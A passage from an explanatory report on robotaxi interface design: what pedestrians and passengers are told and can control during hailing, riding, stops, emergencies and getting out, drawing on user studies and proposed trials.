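5. Run a street trial with the display on for some days and off for others, chosen at random. Film the same crossings throughout. Record safety margins, people stepping back, hard braking by following drivers and the time that cars spend blocked, and interview older and disabled residents who may have started avoiding the route.

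The team should decide before the street trial which results would lead it to remove the display. A sensible rule would be to remove it if more people step in front of cars that aren't yielding, even if pedestrians say they trust the cars more.

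## Designing what passengers are told and can control

Passengers also need to know what a robotaxi is about to do, and they have no driver to ask. They may want to change the destination, stop the car or get help. Deng and He used interviews to study how well real services meet these needs. The interviewees liked the consistent driving and having no driver with them, which let them choose the music or open a window without annoying anyone. They disliked over-cautious driving, fixed stopping points and not knowing what to do in an emergency. All the interviewees were aged 19 to 29, so they probably missed problems that would trouble someone who is frail or unused to apps.

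### Hailing and getting in

Before booking, passengers need to know the fare, the likely wait and exactly where the car will stop. Deng and He's interviewees saw no waiting time until a car had accepted the request, and one waited half an hour before the app cancelled the order without explanation. Another found that an estimated five-minute wait could take ten, so she booked early. A range of 5 to 10 minutes would have been more useful to her.

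Some services stop only at fixed points, which can be at least a ten-minute walk away. Letting passengers choose any point can be worse. One man picked a spot beside 200 metres of guardrail and had to walk along the road with cars passing next to him. The app hadn't shown the guardrail, and he couldn't ask the car to go a little further. An app could offer several safe stopping places, with the walking time to each and a warning about any barriers or steps.

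Passengers unlock the car by Bluetooth, through the app or by entering digits from their phone number, but a blind passenger has to find the car first. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) mentions a prototype that uses vibration and sound to guide people to the vehicle.

Before they set off, passengers should learn how to stop the car, call for help and open the doors. Deng and He found that services didn't show their safety videos on every trip, and that the text in the videos was small and hard to read. In one video, the emergency instruction was to press a door-release button, but on the door's sign it was to pull the handle twice. Pony.ai's cars had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but the researchers found nothing in the car that explained it.

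One interviewee suggested teaching people these things in the app while they wait. An operator could check whether this works by asking first-time riders to point out each control before the car moves. That is a better test than asking them whether the instructions were clear, because people may not realise they have misunderstood.

### Choices during the ride

Passengers could adjust the temperature, music and windows, but had much less control over the journey. They couldn't ask the car to wait while they bought a bottle of water, and one complained that he couldn't choose between routes. Several wanted a faster or gentler driving style, but one woman worried that she would be responsible if she chose a higher speed and the car crashed. An operator that offers these settings should keep every option within the same safety limits and tell passengers who is liable.

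### What explanations do

A car can tell passengers what it has detected, what it is going to do, or why.

| Content | Example | What a passenger can learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the car has detected | "Cyclist ahead" | Whether it has noticed a hazard |
| What it will do | "Changing lanes" | What movement to expect |
| Why | "Stopping because the light is red" | Whether the action makes sense |

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) cites research in which explaining why a car acted improved understanding and trust more than describing the action alone. Telling passengers about a turn beforehand lets them prepare for it, which may also reduce motion sickness, while a message afterwards can only help them make sense of what happened. In an emergency, however, the car should brake before it explains, because at 40 km/h it travels 22 to 33 metres in the two or three seconds it takes to speak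 a short sentence.

Deng and He's interviewees mostly wanted explanations for sudden braking and long stops, though some also wanted the car to announce lane changes. One complained that the explanation was always the same sentence about the traffic being a bit complex.

Specific explanations can reveal the car's mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in virtual reality. The car drove faultlessly every time, but its spoken messages differed. On one ride they were vague, calling a traffic light a "traffic sign" and a bicycle a "vehicle". On the other two they were specific, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. One wrong message called a pedestrian a cyclist. People rated each ride on seven-point scales.

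| Messages | Perceived safety | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 |
| Specific, about 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 |

People felt no safer with specific messages than with vague ones, even when nearly all the specific messages were right. When half were wrong, people felt less safe and more anxious. A company that cared only about these ratings might choose vague messages, because they stay the same no matter how often the car misidentifies things.

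The errors in this experiment never affected the driving, so the extra anxiety didn't reflect any extra danger. But on a real road, a car that misidentified half of what it detected would probably make driving mistakes too, and its passengers would be right to worry. Operators should record and fix identification errors whether or not passengers are told about them.

### Deciding when to speak

Hamid and colleagues tested whether a car should announce every event. In virtual reality, 41 people aged 19 to 30 rode in the passenger seat while watching the road or using a phone. One version played a message at every event. The other announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, but waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point. It did not announce a slight slowdown, or a pedestrian and roadworks that passengers could see.

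The selective version was rated less interruptive than the talkative one, averaging 2.14 rather than 3.71 out of 7, but also less useful, at 3.71 rather than 4.51. Trust in the car's decisions about when to speak was almost identical, at 4.96 for the selective version and 4.95 for the talkative one.

Responses around that average varied with participants' initial trust in AVs. For the events that the selective car didn't announce, people who had distrusted AVs tended to trust its decisions less than the talkative car's, while people who had trusted AVs tended to prefer the silence. The correlation between initial trust and this difference was 0.79. One participant explained that silence took away evidence that the car had detected the event. A new rider might therefore want more announcements than a regular one, and a simple setting would let each choose.

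Delaying messages worked better than leaving them out. People found the two delayed messages better timed than the immediate versions, and about as useful. But Hamid and colleagues decided in advance which messages to delay, so the experiment doesn't show that a car could detect when a passenger is busy.

The same emergency-vehicle message played at the same moment in both versions, yet people found it slightly more interrupting in the quieter car (2.46 against 1.90). It may have stood out more because the car spoke less often. Designers should test whole rides, because people's ratings of one message can depend on how many others they hear.

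### Passengers who can't see the road

Ma and colleagues drove 16 blind and low-vision people around in a people carrier. The driver didn't speak to them, so the ride would feel more like one in an AV. Participants began with a lot of faith in fully automated vehicles but needed information during the ride to build trust. They wanted this information in layers, so a designer could play a short message and give more detail on request.

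They preferred a voice to vibration and other touch signals, which often didn't help unless people could tell what they meant and how to respond. Ma and colleagues argue that designers should also protect passengers' dignity by respecting their competence and independence and not demanding their attention unnecessarily. In practice, a blind passenger should be able to book, check the route and end the ride without having to ask a sighted person.

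In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) tested how much information a car should give passengers through sound. They showed 35 people, 12 of them with visual impairments, three online videos of the same automated trip. The first had only safety-related sounds. The second added information about the car's manoeuvres and the route, and the third also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination. Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 with the least information, 3.97 with the middle amount and 3.94 with the most.

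More information did not help everyone. Ratings of practical usability fell from the second video to the third among participants with visual impairments, but stayed about the same among sighted people. One participant with a visual impairment wanted to turn off the sightseeing messages, while a blind participant praised the description of the destination and wanted more detail, such as the car's current speed. The third video added landmarks and the destination description together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the ratings. Participants also watched at home, so none of them had to get out and find their way, which is when a description of the destination is most useful.

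A sighted participant pointed out another drawback. If a car usually announces pedestrians, a passenger who sees one and hears nothing may worry that the car has missed it. Designers should therefore make the car announce a type of event consistently or tell passengers which events it won't mention.

### When the car stops unexpectedly

*Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no ready response for, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026). One of Deng and He's interviewees was in a robotaxi that met another at a turn, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes. The screen showed only that there was a car ahead.

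A passenger in a stopped car needs to know why it has stopped, whether anyone is dealing with the problem, and whether it is safe to get out. If the operator doesn't know the cause yet, it should say so and tell the passenger when to expect an update.

One of the researchers panicked when her robotaxi began driving abnormally slowly, and she looked for a way to stop it. She couldn't see an emergency button, but eventually noticed a phone icon on the screen and used it to reach customer service. A remote safety driver then took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong.

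The remote driver gave her control that worked, although she almost didn't find it. Other controls may only reassure passengers, such as a help button connected to an overloaded call centre. A sense of control can also come from a car's style. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, surveyed 202 people online about examples of driving, interiors and screens. People who thought the examples were more typical of their intended styles, such as minimalist or sporty, also felt more capable of using an AV. They had not used any controls, so this feeling is not evidence of whether a stop button works.

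One interviewee wanted a physical emergency button that would call for rescue even if the network failed. A button can stop the car without a network, but calling for help needs some kind of connection. Two buttons would be clearer, one to pull over and one to call for help, with a backup connection for the second. The car should confirm immediately that it is pulling over and indicate where it will stop. Comfortable braking from 40 km/h takes more than five seconds, and a passenger who gets no response in that time may think the button is broken.

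An operator should test the buttons by timing how long first-time riders take to stop the car or reach a person who can help, including when the network is down. The operator would learn much less from counting how often customers press them, since nobody pressed the emergency button in van Elburg and colleagues' simulator even when the driving made them uncomfortable.

### Help from people outside the car

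*Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars* (Kaszas and Roberts, 2023) analysed a September 2019 survey of 27,565 people across the European Union. About 70% would be comfortable in a fully automated vehicle with a human operator on board, 37% with one supervising remotely, and 22% with no human supervision. Men were more comfortable than women in all three cases, and the difference grew as supervision decreased.

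Few respondents could have ridden in a robotaxi by then, so the percentages may be very different now. Having a person in the car also has disadvantages. One woman Deng and He interviewed had argued with taxi drivers late at night and found it intimidating.

"Remote supervision" could mean that someone watches one car continuously or answers calls from dozens of them. The difference matters most when many cars fail at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers were inside for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The source is a website that collects odd news, so the details need confirming.

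If 100 stranded passengers call at once and ten staff spend five minutes on each call, the last ten passengers will wait 45 minutes for an answer. A recorded message to every stopped car could tell all of them within seconds what had happened and whether to stay inside. Staff could then answer the most urgent calls first, such as those from passengers who feel ill.

Remote staff also have trouble judging a passenger's condition. In the first nine months of Waymo's service in Austin, emergency services received 99 call-outs to passengers who hadn't responded at the end of a ride, according to PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket*. Staff often couldn't tell whether the person was asleep, drunk or seriously ill. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes waking up in a Waymo as a shock. A loud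 alarm or a vibrating seat might wake most sleepers, but staff should allow only a short time for this because a long delay could harm someone who is ill.

Staff may need a camera to see whether a passenger is all right. Deng and He's interviewees mostly accepted cameras but didn't know how operators used them. One thought the camera was only for calls and recorded nothing, while another wondered whether staff could watch any car whenever they liked. Operators should tell passengers when staff can see or hear them, and a light beside the camera could show when someone is watching live.

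### Getting out

At the end of the ride, passengers need to know where they are and which door is safe to use. One of Deng and He's interviewees said her robotaxi warned her about vehicles approaching from behind. Another interviewee's robotaxi stopped 30 to 50 metres past the right place. A sighted passenger can usually walk back from there, but a blind passenger may not know which way to go.

Colley and colleagues describe interviews in which visually impaired users of Uber and Lyft said they liked drivers to tell them about doors and obstacles at the destination. A robotaxi should therefore give the distance and direction to the entrance, mention any obstacles it has detected, and let the passenger ask a member of staff for help before the car leaves.

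Apollo Go's cars can detect belongings that passengers leave behind. A phone message would help passengers who have already walked away and can't hear a voice reminder in the car.

### Treating psychological safety as an engineering requirement

Designers often deal with confusion and anxiety after users complain. Sirgabsou and colleagues want engineers to look for the causes in advance, as they do with physical hazards. Their method adapts an existing way of analysing accidents. Engineers list the psychological harms they want to prevent, such as loss of trust, and map how the people and the automation control and inform each other. They then look for actions that could cause one of these harms, work out how this would happen, and write requirements to prevent it.

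Engineers tried the method on a Level 3 car with a safety driver, in a restricted test area. If the car went faster than 40 km/h, a safety monitor switched off the automated driving and notified the driver. They analysed this hazard as follows:

1. The car exceeds 40 km/h, so the monitor switches off the automation.
2. It does this without warning the driver first.
3. The driver is surprised and stressed, and may stop trusting the automation.
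4. The new requirement is that the system must inform the driver before it switches off.

It would be better for the car to limit its own speed and keep the automation on than to warn the driver earlier, because this would remove the cause of the surprise. A car accelerating at 1 m/s² gains 3.6 km/h every second, so a two-second warning would have to start at about 33 km/h, and the driver would get many needless warnings in ordinary driving. Two seconds would also be far too short for a safe handover. Kaszas and Roberts cite a simulator experiment in which drivers took 15 seconds on average to regain control.

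The method's A-to-D ratings help engineers decide which hazard to fix first. This hazard would get a B if they expected it to cause moderate psychological strain, gave it the second-highest rating for exposure, and judged it difficult for the driver to control. If they decided that a warning made it "normally controllable", the rating would improve to an A.

Sirgabsou and colleagues identified nine hazards and found the method clear and useful, but they did not test whether the resulting requirements made anyone less anxious. The method should also suit robotaxis. One requirement was to confirm when an intervention is over, which would have helped the researcher in the slow robotaxi.

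### Testing whether reassurance is warranted

A reassuring interface can raise trust without making the car more reliable. Brandt and colleagues used virtual reality to study how a car should tell passengers that it is bringing itself to a safe stop. Deng and He report that trust increased when the researchers added audio to the text, and again when they added a human avatar. Omeiza and colleagues cite research showing that placebo explanations can have positive effects similar to those of real ones.

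Reassurance is useful when it matches the facts. A calm voice may keep a passenger from stepping out into traffic when the car is the safest place to be, but it is harmful if it persuades her to stay in a car she should leave or to keep using a service that often fails. Researchers need to test the interface with both a reliable car and an unreliable one to find out whether its reassurance helps or harms passengers.

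Suppose researchers randomly assign people to four groups in a simulator. Two groups ride in a car that handles 99 junctions out of 100 properly, and two in a car that handles only 80. For each car, one group has a plain interface and the other has a reassuring one. Everyone passes through 20 junctions, so the worse car fails at about four of them. Afterwards, people estimate how many junctions out of 100 their car would handle properly. The average estimates below are invented.

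| | Reliable car (99 of 100) | Unreliable car (80 of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain interface | 90 | 75 |
| Reassuring interface | 95 | 93 |

The reassuring interface brings people's estimates closer to the truth for the reliable car. But people with this interface overestimate the unreliable car by 13 junctions out of 100, and rate it almost as highly as the reliable one. A company that tested only its best car would miss this and conclude that the interface had improved calibration.

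The researchers should also end some rides with a stall and record how long people wait before calling for help. In some of these stalls, the car should be unable to contact staff itself, so help comes only if the passenger calls. If passengers with the reassuring interface wait longer in those stalls, the interface is delaying help.
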